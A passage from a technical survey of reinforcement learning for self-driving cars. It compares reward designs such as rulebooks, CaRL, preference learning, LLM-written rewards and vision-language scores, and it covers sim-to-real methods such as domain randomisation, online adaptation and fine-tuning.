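Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested how well such an order matches human judgement. They wrote 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups, because the rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, too many to choose from directly. They then compared the resulting rankings with people's choices between pairs of drives in 92 scenarios. The rulebook matched people's choices on 80.9 percent of pairs, close to the 82.3 percent achieved by a statistical model trained on such choices. The typical annotator agreed with the overall verdict only about 84 percent of the time, which left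 little room for improvement.

Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to between 85 and 86 percent. Part of this gain may be overfitting, because the search was scored on the same judgements it used. But one of the changes makes sense, because the default order ranked a swerve higher when pedestrians walked close to the car, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. The study left out progress and comfort because the dataset could not support them, so it does not test the trade-off between progress and the rules that makes the lorry case hard.

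### Training a policy on a priority order

nuTonomy used rulebooks for planning, where a program compares complete paths. Reinforcement learning has to compare uncertain predictions of future reward, and a strict order handles these badly. If clearance ranks above progress, even a negligible gain in clearance justifies standing still. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) has an example in which a car doing 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. One of them might step into the road, so the paper gives each possible path a probability distribution of violations instead of a single value.

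Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, put an order inside the learning algorithm. Their ranking was safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The policy chooses among fixed combinations of target speed and sideways offset:

1. For each objective, the network predicts the distribution of returns that each action would bring.
2. Starting with safety, the program removes actions that are worse than another by more than a tolerance ε.
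3. It compares the remaining actions on the next objective, and so on down the list.
4. The car takes one of the actions that are left at the end, at random.

During training, the same filter stops the network from learning to value progress that depends on unsafe actions. The team tested the method at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, the results were:

| Method | Success | Collision |
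|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Priority order, ε = 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Priority order, ε = 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% |

The order helped considerably with the smaller tolerance, but with the larger one it did no better than a weighted sum. The designer has to tune tolerances instead of weights, and these can matter just as much. Even the best version collided in more than a third of drives.

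A weighted sum can also imitate a strict order. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) proves that the sum will rank any two choices correctly if its weights are far enough apart. For three rules whose violations are each scored in whole numbers from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 are enough. When violations vary continuously, two choices can be almost equal on the top rule, so the weights must be much further apart. Such weights would make training updates noisy, as a huge crash penalty does. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) takes the milder approach of deriving the weights from levels of priority. When a collision or other final event occurs, only that event counts towards the reward.

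### CaRL's single reward

*CaRL* has almost no terms to rank. Its reward for each step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) · p₁ · p₂ · … − T.

Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a minor rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 while the car breaks that rule. A major infraction ends the drive. T is a penalty of 1 point for colliding or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

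This form can solve the lorry problem with one number. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 10 m of a 1 km route, but only half that while it is out of its lane. With a lorry 40 m before the end, the car loses 4 points if it waits. If it passes, it earns 1.5 points for 30 m in the other lane and 1 point for the last 10 m, so it passes. Behind the tractor, the car can still collect its full reward by following to the destination, but would lose 5 points by overtaking with 100 m in the other lane, so it stays behind.

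Unlike in the first example, the total reward is limited to 100 points, so driving faster does not earn more. But discounting still makes arriving sooner worth more. Strong discounting, or a time limit too short to finish the route behind the tractor, would bring the problem back.

A reward with so few hints needs a lot of training. Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million steps, with larger batches, raised CaRL's driving score on a set of long CARLA routes from 31 to 64. The larger run took a week on eight GPUs. On the same routes, Roach, whose reward gives many hints, scored 22 with its published settings, and an imitation planner scored 62. A rule-based planner scored highest, at 73, but it reads the type of each upcoming hazard from the benchmark. On nuPlan's Val14 test, CaRL reports scores of 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, the highest among the learned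 planners compared.

CaRL covers more situations than its short formula suggests, but only those in the simulator. The CARLA policy trained on the same seven types of hazard it was tested on, in towns also used in the test. It sometimes missed motorway exits. Its comfort limits were deliberately wide because no human reference values exist for CARLA's vehicle physics, so the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car. On nuPlan, the developers had to add a constant bonus for each step because drives last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. Without the bonus, the policy would have had no incentive to avoid a crash after finishing.

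### Rewards inferred from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from recorded drives to a reward function that would explain them. A common version describes each drive x by a list of measurements f(x), such as progress, following distance and line crossings. It assumes that people choose a drive with probability proportional to exp(w · f(x)), where w is the list of weights. Training then changes the weights in the direction

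(average f over human drives) − (average f over drives that the current weights favour).

If people cross fewer lines than the current weights predict, the penalty for crossing grows. Abouelazm and colleagues (2024) review versions that learn the weights, the individual terms or the whole reward, and warn that the method needs a lot of computation and diverse data.

Weights learned from recorded driving are still the same in every situation. If the recorded drivers pass stopped lorries but stay behind tractors, the learned penalty would be a compromise that suits neither case. A neural network that learns the whole reward could treat the two cases differently, if the recordings contain enough of both and its input distinguishes them.

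Recorded drivers also have bad habits. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that they often exceeded the speed limit, and that they broke the safe-distance rule even more often and by a larger margin. The paper suggests using such measurements to make rewards more human-like. That would make a policy's driving more familiar to people, but it would also teach the policy to tailgate, so someone still has to decide which habits are sensible flexibility and which are faults.

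Preference learning asks people to compare drives instead. The usual model gives the probability that a person prefers drive A to drive B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the learned reward for the whole drive. If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that 88 percent of people will choose A. Training adjusts R until its predictions fit the answers.

People's answers can depend on how well they believe the car drives. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants saw pairs of legal drives along the same route. In one pair, the car stayed behind a slow vehicle in one drive, and overtook it and got further in the other. To choose the overtaking drive, a participant has to trust the car to return to its lane without a mishap. If people assume a skilful driver when they answer, the learned reward may encourage a clumsy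 policy to overtake.

### Imitation with reinforcement learning

A policy can also learn the unwritten rules directly by copying people, which leaves the reward function to cover only what the recordings lack. Training then maximises a combined objective such as

(expected return) + λ · (average log-probability of the human's action),

where λ sets the strength of the imitation. In the lorry case, the recordings contain drivers who cross the line for a stopped lorry and wait behind a tractor. The policy can learn this distinction without any term for it, provided that the reward does not contradict it.

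In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu and colleagues (2022) applied this to more than 100,000 miles of city driving, using simple rewards. They sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenarios, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38 percent.

Results from later systems support the same conclusion. RAD's policy collided less often when trained with the best mix of PPO and imitation than with either method alone. Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training also made policies collide less often among replayed human drivers.

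This is probably the most convincing way to cover ordinary situations, because the human data contain far more conventions than a designer could list. It is weakest in rare situations. A policy that has rarely encountered an ambulance gets little guidance from imitation, and a reward for avoiding collisions does not train it to pull over. The designer also has another weight to choose, λ. The policy gives up human habits that the reward does not measure if λ is too small, and copies human mistakes that the reward was meant to correct if it is too large.

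### Reward weights as an input

A developer can draw the reward weights w at random for every drive, rather than fixing them before training, and give them to the policy as an input. The reward is w · f, where f lists the individual terms, and the policy learns a suitable way to drive for each w. After training, the developer can choose the weights that give the best behaviour. Abouelazm and colleagues mention earlier policies of this kind whose comfort or aggressiveness can be adjusted without retraining.

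GIGAFLOW's strong results with randomised reward weights suggest that one network can learn many trade-offs. Those results are for the whole system, so they do not measure how much the random weights contributed.

Tuning takes much less computation with this method because testing a new set of weights no longer requires a new training run. The method does not solve the lorry problem by itself, because each w still defines a fixed weighted sum. A separate program could lower the penalty for crossing when the lane is blocked, but it would have to recognise the blocked lane with real sensors while the car drives. Bogdoll and colleagues needed that information only in the simulator.

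### One generation of REvolve

Language models can write the reward function as program code. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, combined this with evolution, using people's judgements as the fitness function. The individuals in the population are reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one. A generation runs as follows:

1. **Writing.** GPT-4 receives a description of the task and a list of variables from the simulator, such as speed. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each a sum of terms that it chooses itself.
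2. **Training.** Each function trains one policy for 500,000 steps in AirSim, a driving simulator with realistic images. This takes about 50 hours on 16 GPUs.
3. **Comparison.** Ten people each watch 20 pairs of clips, 30 to 40 seconds long. They choose the better drive in each pair and tick boxes for what was good or bad about it.
4. **Scoring.** The Elo system, known from chess, turns the choices into a fitness score for each function.
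5. **Selection.** The population is divided into 13 groups. A new function joins its group only if it scores at least the group's average.
6. **Variation.** The program picks parents, favouring those with high scores. Half the time GPT-4 mutates one parent by changing a single term, such as the one for smoothness. Otherwise it combines the best terms of two parents. The evaluators' comments are part of its instructions.

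The new functions then go through training and comparison in turn. Seven generations take about two weeks and train more than 100 policies.

A new group of people compared the best policies from several methods. A human driver received an Elo score of 1586, and REvolve received 1575. Eureka, an earlier method that keeps only the best reward function from each round, scored 1499, and a policy trained with a reward function designed by experts scored 1397. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer REvolve's driving to that of the policy trained with the experts' reward 74 percent of the time, and the human's driving to REvolve's 52 percent of the time.

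The near tie with a human did not hold in harder traffic. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward function to train new policies in two other simulated environments. In the one with more moving cars, the policy lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all of them. The policy trained with the expert-designed reward averaged only 71. The team suspects that the vision part of the policy sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, in which case a better reward would not have helped much.

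In REvolve, much of what the reward specifies depends on which clips the evaluators see. They cannot reward a car for passing a lorry correctly if no clip contains a lorry, and a serious fault that appears once an hour will rarely appear in a 40-second clip. Unlike a learned preference model, the resulting reward is readable code, so a designer can calculate its score for a crash and a parked car before any training.

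### Scoring scenes against descriptions

A vision-language model can judge the scene itself. CLIP, a widely used one, converts images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and an image and a sentence that match have similar embeddings. According to Huang and colleagues, VLM-RL was the first to base a driving reward on a pair of opposite descriptions, one of a good scene and one of a bad one. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, give a formula of this type:

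r = ½ cos(v, u_good) − ½ cos(v, u_bad).

Here v is the embedding of the current bird's-eye view, and u_good and u_bad are the embeddings of sentences such as "no collisions occur" and "the car is about to crash". The cosine measures similarity. If the scene has a similarity of 0.27 to the good description and 0.23 to the bad one, the reward is 0.02. Subtracting the bad similarity from the good one removes much of what both have in common, such as the fact that the image shows a road.

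A parked car would score well on a description like "no collisions occur", so DriveVLM-RL multiplies the score from the descriptions by terms for the vehicle's state. It also uses a second, larger vision-language model to reason about risk, and an attention mechanism controls when that model runs. VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL both use vision-language models only in training, so the finished policies are small and fast. Huang and colleagues call DriveVLM-RL's collision avoidance state of the art, but the developers of both methods had tested them only in CARLA.

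DriveMind writes new descriptions when the scene differs enough from recent scenes. It also adds a reward for good driving, which multiplies four scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. In the CARLA town where it trained, the policy averaged 19.4 km/h, completed 98 percent of its routes and had almost no collisions. Its success rate was more than 4 percent higher than those of the methods it was compared with, including VLM-RL and REvolve.

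Wasif and colleagues describe the product of the four scores as a safety veto, because it is zero if any score is zero. But their full formula adds the reward from the descriptions separately, so a car that has left its lane can still earn reward. The product also recreates the lorry problem, because a car that moves far enough off centre to pass loses this part of its reward. The example sentences about crashes do not mention solid lines. A designer could write a sentence about solid lines, but would have to check whether CLIP reliably distinguishes a legal crossing from an illegal one.

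### Benchmark scores as rewards

A developer can avoid writing a reward by training on the score of a benchmark. The main NAVSIM score has the form

The reward is (no collision at fault) × (on the drivable area) × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12.

The oncoming lane is drivable, so the score doesn't penalize crossing a solid line. This lets the car pass the lorry, but it also gives the car no reason to stay behind the tractor when the oncoming lane is clear. Zhu and colleagues measured a drop in driving-direction compliance in a ReCogDrive model trained on this score. This is a mild form of gaming, since the model also improved at much of what the score does measure.

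*CaRL* designed its reward so that a perfect drive would also get a perfect CARLA score, which means the policy learns the benchmark's conventions. For example, CARLA penalizes the ego vehicle when another car hits it from behind. This may teach a policy to get out of the way of careless drivers, but it could also discourage necessary braking. Chang and colleagues object that nuPlan and NAVSIM use weighted scores without an explicit order of priority among the rules.

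Training on a benchmark also makes its score weaker evidence of good driving, so developers who train on one should report results on rules that the score omits. The 19 rules of *ScenicRules* could serve this purpose, because they include driving on the correct side of the road and keeping a distance from pedestrians.

### Computing the reward on a real car

A trained policy doesn't need a reward to drive, so the reward function can use any information in the simulator. But developers who want to continue training on a real vehicle, or to compare the policy's return there with its return in simulation, have to compute the reward from sensors. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues notes that collision damage, which some reward functions use, is extremely hard to calculate outside a simulator. The car's speed at impact is a more practical substitute.

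| Source of the reward | What people still have to specify | Can a real car compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change with the situation | When each exception applies | Only if it reliably detects the exception |
| Rulebook | The rules, their order and any tolerances | Speed and lane rules, mostly; fault in a collision, hardly |
| CaRL | Which events end a drive, and which situations to simulate | Progress, yes; infractions need accurate perception |
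| Human driving or preferences | Whose driving or judgement to trust | Yes, if the learned reward uses only sensor data |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | The balance between the two | The imitation part, from recordings |
| Weights as an input | The weights to use on the road | As far as it can measure each term |
| REvolve | The variables, the clips and the evaluators | Only if the code uses variables that it can measure |
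| Scene descriptions | The wording | Yes, but its accuracy is unproven |
| Benchmark score | Whatever the benchmark leaves out | Usually only afterwards, from labelled recordings |

DriveMind is the only one of these systems whose developers tested the reward on real images. Wasif and colleagues converted 10,000 dash-cam frames into bird's-eye views and compared the distribution of rewards with the one from CARLA. The two were similar, and their cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.105. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the reward carries over to real scenes, because a reward that gave every image the same score would have matched perfectly. A better test would check whether real scenes that people consider dangerous get lower rewards than safe ones.

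For a first road policy, the best starting point is probably imitation combined with a short reward like CaRL's, because the policy can learn driving conventions from imitation and the consequences of mistakes from the reward. Engineers can then use a rulebook to test the finished policy. Because the rulebook isn't used in training, it doesn't have to produce smooth training signals, and engineers can add a rule for lorries, ambulances or farm animals without retraining the policy.

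## Training a policy to tolerate simulator errors

Even a simulator built from good measurements has errors, and a policy trained in it usually drives worse on the real vehicle than its simulated return suggests. This happens even when the errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Developers can reduce the problem by training across many versions of the simulator, or by using data from the real vehicle to adjust the policy or the simulator.

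### Why the simulated return is too high

Suppose two policies would each earn a return of 100 on the road, and the simulator's score for each is independently 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring policy will see a score of 110 three times out of four and 90 otherwise, for an average of 105. With ten such policies, the best score is almost always 110, and reinforcement learning in effect chooses among far more than ten. The errors average out for any single policy, but choosing the highest score tends to select policies that the simulator overrates.

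Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They describe a simulator by a list of parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and treat the true values as a random draw from a probability distribution. The developer trains on n simulators with parameters ξ₁ to ξₙ from the same distribution. If J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in simulator ξ, then

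bias = E[ max_π (1/n) · (J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ)) ] − max_π E[ J(π, ξ) ].

The first term is the return that the best policy for each set of training simulators gets on that set, averaged over sets. The second is the highest average return that any single policy can achieve over the whole distribution. The bias is never negative, because the best policy for a given set gets at least as high a return on that set as the policy that is best overall.

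Ordinary training in one simulator is the case n = 1. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected winning score cannot rise as n grows, so training on more simulators tends to reduce the bias. Their algorithm estimates how much another policy could outperform the current one on a set of simulators, and stops training when the difference is small enough. They ran the resulting policies on two real balancing devices without further training.

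The proof assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If all the simulators leave out the same thing, drawing more of them does not help. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved policies between a bicycle model, which has no tyre slip, and a simulator with tyre friction and suspension. Policies trained with the fuller physics succeeded in 99.5 percent of drives in the bicycle model, but policies trained in the bicycle model succeeded in only 47.3 percent of drives with the fuller physics. Varying the bicycle model's wheelbase during training would not have exposed the policies to skids.

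### Average return and worst-case return

Domain randomisation draws new parameters from a distribution ν, usually at the start of each drive, and trains the policy to

maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ν.

Worst-case training considers only the least favourable simulator in a set Ξ:

maximise over π: min J(π, ξ), over all ξ in Ξ.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe an approach close to the second, in which a second policy learns to apply disturbances that destabilise the first.

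Braking shows how the two objectives differ. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops from speed v in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose traffic leaves the car a gap of 15 m, and the car ahead may hit something and stop dead. Ignoring delays, the figures are:

| Friction | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 15 m |
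|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry) | 12.3 m | 55 km/h |
| 0.4 (wet) | 24.6 m | 39 km/h |
| 0.3 (slippery) | 32.8 m | 34 km/h |

A policy trained only at a friction coefficient of 0.8 learns that a 15 m gap is enough at 50 km/h. If the car ahead stops instantly on the wet road, the policy's car hits it at 31 km/h. A policy trained for the worst case never exceeds 34 km/h in this traffic, even on a dry road where 55 km/h would be safe.

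Maximising the average return can produce a policy that is unsafe in less common conditions. Suppose friction is 0.8 in 90 percent of simulated drives and 0.3 in the other 10 percent. Each km/h of speed adds a point, the car ahead stops dead in one drive in 1,000, and a collision subtracts 100,000 points. Without information about friction, the policy has to choose one speed for all roads. At 55 km/h, collisions subtract an average of 100 points per slippery drive, or 10 points per drive overall, so the expected return is 45. At 34 km/h, the policy avoids collisions and its return is 34. Maximising the average therefore selects 55 km/h, which is unsafe on every slippery road. Maximising the worst-case return selects 34 km/h, because the expected return at 55 km/h on a slippery road is −45.

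A policy that can infer the friction from the car's recent motion avoids both faults. It drives at 55 km/h on dry roads and 34 km/h on slippery ones, and scores 52.9.

In simulation, Zhu and colleagues gave some policies the depth of water on the road and the type of asphalt as inputs. At the most dangerous moment of a drive, these policies needed to brake at 27.8 m/s² on average to avoid a collision, compared with 58.7 m/s² for policies without the information. Both groups reached their destinations equally often. But tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can provide only 7.8 m/s², so even the informed policies got into situations from which no car could brake in time. The test was also extreme, with a friction coefficient of about 0.001, and the informed policies didn't have to infer the road conditions.

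### Tests in which randomisation was decisive

Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni (2022), in *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, tested randomisation in Duckietown, a miniature town where small robots follow lanes by camera. They trained their policies by imitation, not reinforcement learning. The expert was a conventional controller that used the robot's exact position in the simulator. For one policy, the simulator changed the lighting, textures, camera settings, robot size and physical parameters at every reset. Another used image translation, and a third had no help with transfer. The results on the real track were:

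| Training | Time on the track (maximum 60 s) | Road tiles covered |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 60 s | 20 |
| Image translation | 60 s | 18.5 |
| Neither | 1 s | 4.5 |

Each policy had only two runs, and the team tuned the robot's speed separately for each. The last row is also hard to explain, because 4.5 tiles in one second would be over 13 times the speed of the randomised policy. Still, the difference between lasting a full minute and failing immediately is too large to be explained by these problems. The test does not separate the effect of varied images from that of varied physics.

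Researchers have also used randomisation with reinforcement learning on other small vehicles. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to drift a one-tenth-scale car, randomising the path, the starting state, the tyre parameters and the disturbances during a drive. Without further training, the policy drifted the real car through figures of eight and bends of varying tightness. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation made the real robot vibrate strongly and fall over immediately.

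Simulated scores did not predict these failures, so a developer who relied on them could easily have put the wrong policy on the vehicle. The Duckietown policy trained without randomisation had travelled slightly farther in simulation than the randomised one. The bicycle policy that later fell over had stayed upright in 95 percent of simulated runs, about as often as the others.

For full-size cars, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. In *TerraZero*, a policy trained with randomisation on Las Vegas streets scored as well in other cities as one trained on all of them. The paper attributes this to the randomisation, but the comparison did not vary the amount of randomisation.

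### Choosing the range

Too much variation has a cost, as it did with noise in the 1995 Khepera experiment. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, note that wide randomisation makes training unstable and policies overly cautious, because the task changes from one drive to the next. They reduced the burden on the policy by having it learn only a correction:

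command = (output of a conventional controller) + (learned correction).

The conventional controller came from a standard model of the powertrain and worked reasonably well before any training. While the program varied the physical parameters, the policy learned to correct for what that model left out, including play between the gear teeth. Because the correction has a fixed maximum size, the team could calculate in advance how far it might push the system off target. The policy worked on a real test bench without further tuning. This approach suits steering and speed control, which have good conventional controllers, better than decisions such as when to merge.

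The randomisation range can also be optimised. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) describes two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a distribution of simulator parameters, and the inner loop trains a policy on it. The outer loop then scores the distribution by how well that policy performs in the real environment.

The score used to choose the distribution's parameters should come from real driving. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) warns that a program which chooses them by simulated return can simply make the task easier, for instance by making every road dry. Each real score, however, requires a newly trained policy and a set of road tests. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reduces the number of tests by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next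 distribution.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe two options that require fewer resources. A program can gradually widen the simulator's parameter ranges as the policy succeeds, or estimate them from recordings of the real system. The first option requires no real data, but it may widen a range far beyond the conditions the vehicle will encounter.

### Adapting while the car drives

Online adaptation lets the policy estimate the current conditions and respond to them. A well-known version, rapid motor adaptation, works roughly like this:

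1. In the simulator, the policy trains with the randomised parameters as an extra input, which an encoder network compresses to a few numbers.
2. A second network learns to estimate those numbers from the last moments of observations and commands.
3. On the real vehicle, the second network supplies the estimate. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

*TerraTransfer* (2026) does something like the first step for cars. In its self-play simulator, each vehicle has its own length and width, and its throttle and steering response varies from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The policy receives all these values. For a real car, an engineer can get the length and width from a data sheet, but has to measure the response or train a network to estimate it.

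Adaptation can also update a model of the vehicle instead of the policy. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) predicts the motion of an off-road vehicle with a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand:

predicted motion = c₁g₁(s, a) + c₂g₂(s, a) + …,

where s is the state and a the command. Only the weights c₁, c₂ and so on change during the drive, so the model can adjust within seconds when the vehicle moves from pavement to gravel. *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (2026) instead summarises recent motion in a single input to a large network. Both need a controller that uses the model to compare possible commands, which a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning does not do.

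Learning to adapt has some theoretical support. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy for a randomised simulator loses little compared with the best policy for the real environment. The total loss grows more slowly than the length of the drive, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the drive gets longer. One condition is that the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that the known bounds of this kind also require a finite set of actions, whereas steering is continuous. A small average loss also doesn't rule out a crash in the first minute of driving.

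The main practical difficulty is that friction is hard to estimate during gentle driving. At friction coefficients of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, tyres can slow a car at up to 7.8, 3.9 and 2.9 m/s², so a car braking at 2 m/s² slows almost identically on all three roads. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) learns the local friction while a vehicle drifts, when its tyres are at their limit, but an ordinary car rarely reaches that limit before an emergency.

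The friction estimate also arrives late. If the network needs one second of motion to make it, a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m in that time, which is more than it needs to brake to a stop on a dry road. If friction never changes during a simulated drive, the policy may also learn that an estimate stays valid until the end. This is a form of simulator exploitation, and it fails when a real car reaches an icy bridge. Changing the friction mid-drive during training prevents this, and encourages the policy to slow down when other evidence, such as the air temperature, suggests ice.

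### Correcting the simulator with real data

System identification adjusts parameters that the simulator already has. If the model's form is wrong, a developer can add a neural network that learns the remaining error from recorded drives:

next state = simulator(s, a) + correction(s, a).

Grounded action transformation corrects the policy's commands before they reach the simulator. If the real wheels turn 8 degrees when the policy commands 10, a network learns to pass 8 degrees to the simulator. The policy then trains on a simulated car that responds like the real one.

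Both methods need recordings of the real vehicle in the situations that the policy will meet. A correction learned from calm driving is unreliable during a skid, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors as it would any other simulator errors. Developers therefore often alternate between training the policy, recording the vehicle and correcting the simulator. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* points out that, in such schemes, the training and the correction each need sensible results from the other. A poor early policy produces unhelpful recordings, which lead to a poor correction.

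### Changing one thing at a time

A curriculum introduces difficulties in stages. Huang and colleagues trained their van's policy for a million steps with exact maps and the new outputs of curvature and speed, then for another 500,000 steps with camera-based maps, starting from the first stage's weights. They separated the two changes because they had observed instability in preliminary work, though not in a controlled comparison. This kind of curriculum needs a simulator that can reproduce the real inputs and outputs separately, but it needs no real driving data.

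A lower collision rate in a later stage can be misleading, because the policy may simply be driving less. When Huang and colleagues applied the curriculum to a policy with a different reward function, its collision rate fell from 0.65 to 0.33 in the second stage. But its average drive also shrank from 151 to 72 m, and their measure of collisions per kilometre rose from 16.3 to 25.7.

The team also proves a limit on how much return the policy can lose when it moves from simulated to real camera-based maps:

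loss ≤ 2R · D / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward per step and D, from 0 to 1, measures how different the two kinds of map are statistically. With γ = 0.98, the limit is 5,000 · R · D. The largest possible return is only 50R, so if rewards are never negative, the guarantee is empty once D exceeds 0.01. It identifies what to reduce but does not predict performance on the road.

Curricula can also increase the randomisation during training. Esmaeili Nasab Lahijan found that gradually increasing the noise was essential for the miniature robot. With any curriculum, habits from an easy early stage may persist, such as relying on every small movement on an exact map.

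### Fine-tuning on real driving

Fine-tuning continues the training on the real vehicle. *CARoL* (2025) started with two off-road policies, trained in simulation at friction coefficients of 0.9 and 0.4. The real terrain was a field of rocks with an estimated friction coefficient between 0.57 and 0.73. The researchers drove the vehicle by hand for 20 trials to measure how closely this terrain resembled each simulated one. They then adapted the policies by alternately driving and retraining, and in the last two rounds the vehicle reached its goal every time.

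A policy may need little extra driving to adjust to a small change. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a fixed function to keep a simulated race car's commands within the grip of its tyres. When the grip limit was lowered from 1.15g to 1.0g, the car immediately kept within the new limit, but its driving was no longer optimal. According to the paper, a few episodes of further training restore near-optimal performance.

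Larger changes require many hours of driving. At 20 steps a second, a PPO update based on 8,000 steps needs almost seven minutes of driving, so 1,000 updates need 111 hours. The car must also compute its own reward, and a safety driver has to catch its mistakes. After each intervention, the data doesn't show what would have happened without it. Rare dangers seldom appear in the new data, and a policy fine-tuned during a dry month may lose what it learned about wet roads. Mixing simulated drives into every update helps prevent this.

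### Eighteen methods compared on traffic lights

The broadest comparison of such methods used policies that control traffic lights rather than cars. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on policies that decide every ten seconds which directions get a green light. They trained the policies in one traffic simulator and used a second to stand in for the real world. They first calibrated the two simulators to agree closely, then introduced one kind of mismatch at a time, in 33 settings across ten road networks. For most settings, they measured how much longer journeys took.

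| Mismatch | What helped most | Did it help reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Signals change late | Predicting the traffic at the moment the command takes effect | Yes |
| Some signal changes are forbidden | Randomising the rules in training and blocking forbidden commands | Yes |
| Faulty or limited sensors | Reconstructing the true readings | No |
| Different driving behaviour and weather | Randomisation and estimating the parameters, about equally | No |
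| Different objective | Inferring the real reward weights | It never did harm, because it could keep the original policy |

The best methods usually estimated what the mismatch had changed, instead of making the policy insensitive to it. Few methods helped in every case. When sensors failed completely, even the best method often made the policy perform worse than it did with no method. Delay did the most damage but was among the easiest problems to correct, so the size of a problem did not predict how hard it was to fix.

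The delay results are the most relevant to driving. One method, which trained the policy with the delay but let it act only on the current observation, recovered little of the lost performance. Methods that predicted the later state recovered most of it, even when the real delay was up to three times the one they assumed. This supports giving a driving policy its own recent commands as an input.

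The study provides limited evidence about cars. Al Rafi and colleagues ran each test with a single random seed, and their "real" world was also a simulator, from which some methods could use up to 100 hours of traffic. The study also tested traffic-light control, where a poor decision lengthens a queue, rather than driving, where it can cause a crash within seconds.

The weaker showing of randomisation in *Sim2Signal* is consistent with the Duckietown result, because the main comparison in Duckietown was with no transfer method, and image translation did nearly as well. The type of error probably matters too. The colour of a road surface has no effect on how a car should steer, so a policy loses nothing by ignoring it. Friction, load and delay change what the car should do, and a policy that cannot detect them has to use one compromise for all conditions. Developers can therefore randomise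 colours and lighting freely, but a policy trained with randomised friction or delay also needs enough recent observations and commands to infer the current value.

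## Measuring the gap and judging simulation evidence

The Duckietown and bicycle policies that failed on real vehicles had both driven well in simulation. Before putting a policy on a public road, a developer therefore needs to know how far to trust the simulator's verdict. That depends on three things:

- whether simulated sensor data and vehicle movements match real ones;
- whether the same policy drives alike in the simulator and on the road;
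- whether the simulator ranks different policies in the same order as the road does.

A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, its images may look real while its brakes respond too quickly.

### A procedure for a closed track

A developer can check all three on a closed track, with a safety driver in the car:

1. Drive the real car by hand through a set of scenarios and record its sensors, commands and position. Rebuild the scenarios in the simulator, replay the commands there and compare the results.
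2. Choose several policies, including some mediocre ones. Run them all in the simulator and write down the results before any track test.
3. Run the same policies, with the same weights, on the track. Use the same starting positions and the same definition of success.
4. Compare the results scenario by scenario, then policy by policy.
5. List the speeds, weather and manoeuvres that the tests covered. The results say little about the simulator's accuracy outside them.

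The mediocre policies matter because a set of policies that all succeed everywhere gives the simulator nothing to rank.

### Comparing the data

For vehicle movements, Aljalbout and colleagues describe the offline replay error. Like system identification, it compares simulated and real states under the same recorded commands:

E = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²,

where T is the number of recorded moments. The measure is cheap because it needs only recordings, but nothing corrects the simulated car during the replay. A long replay therefore exaggerates small errors that a policy would steer out, and a short one hides slow drift.

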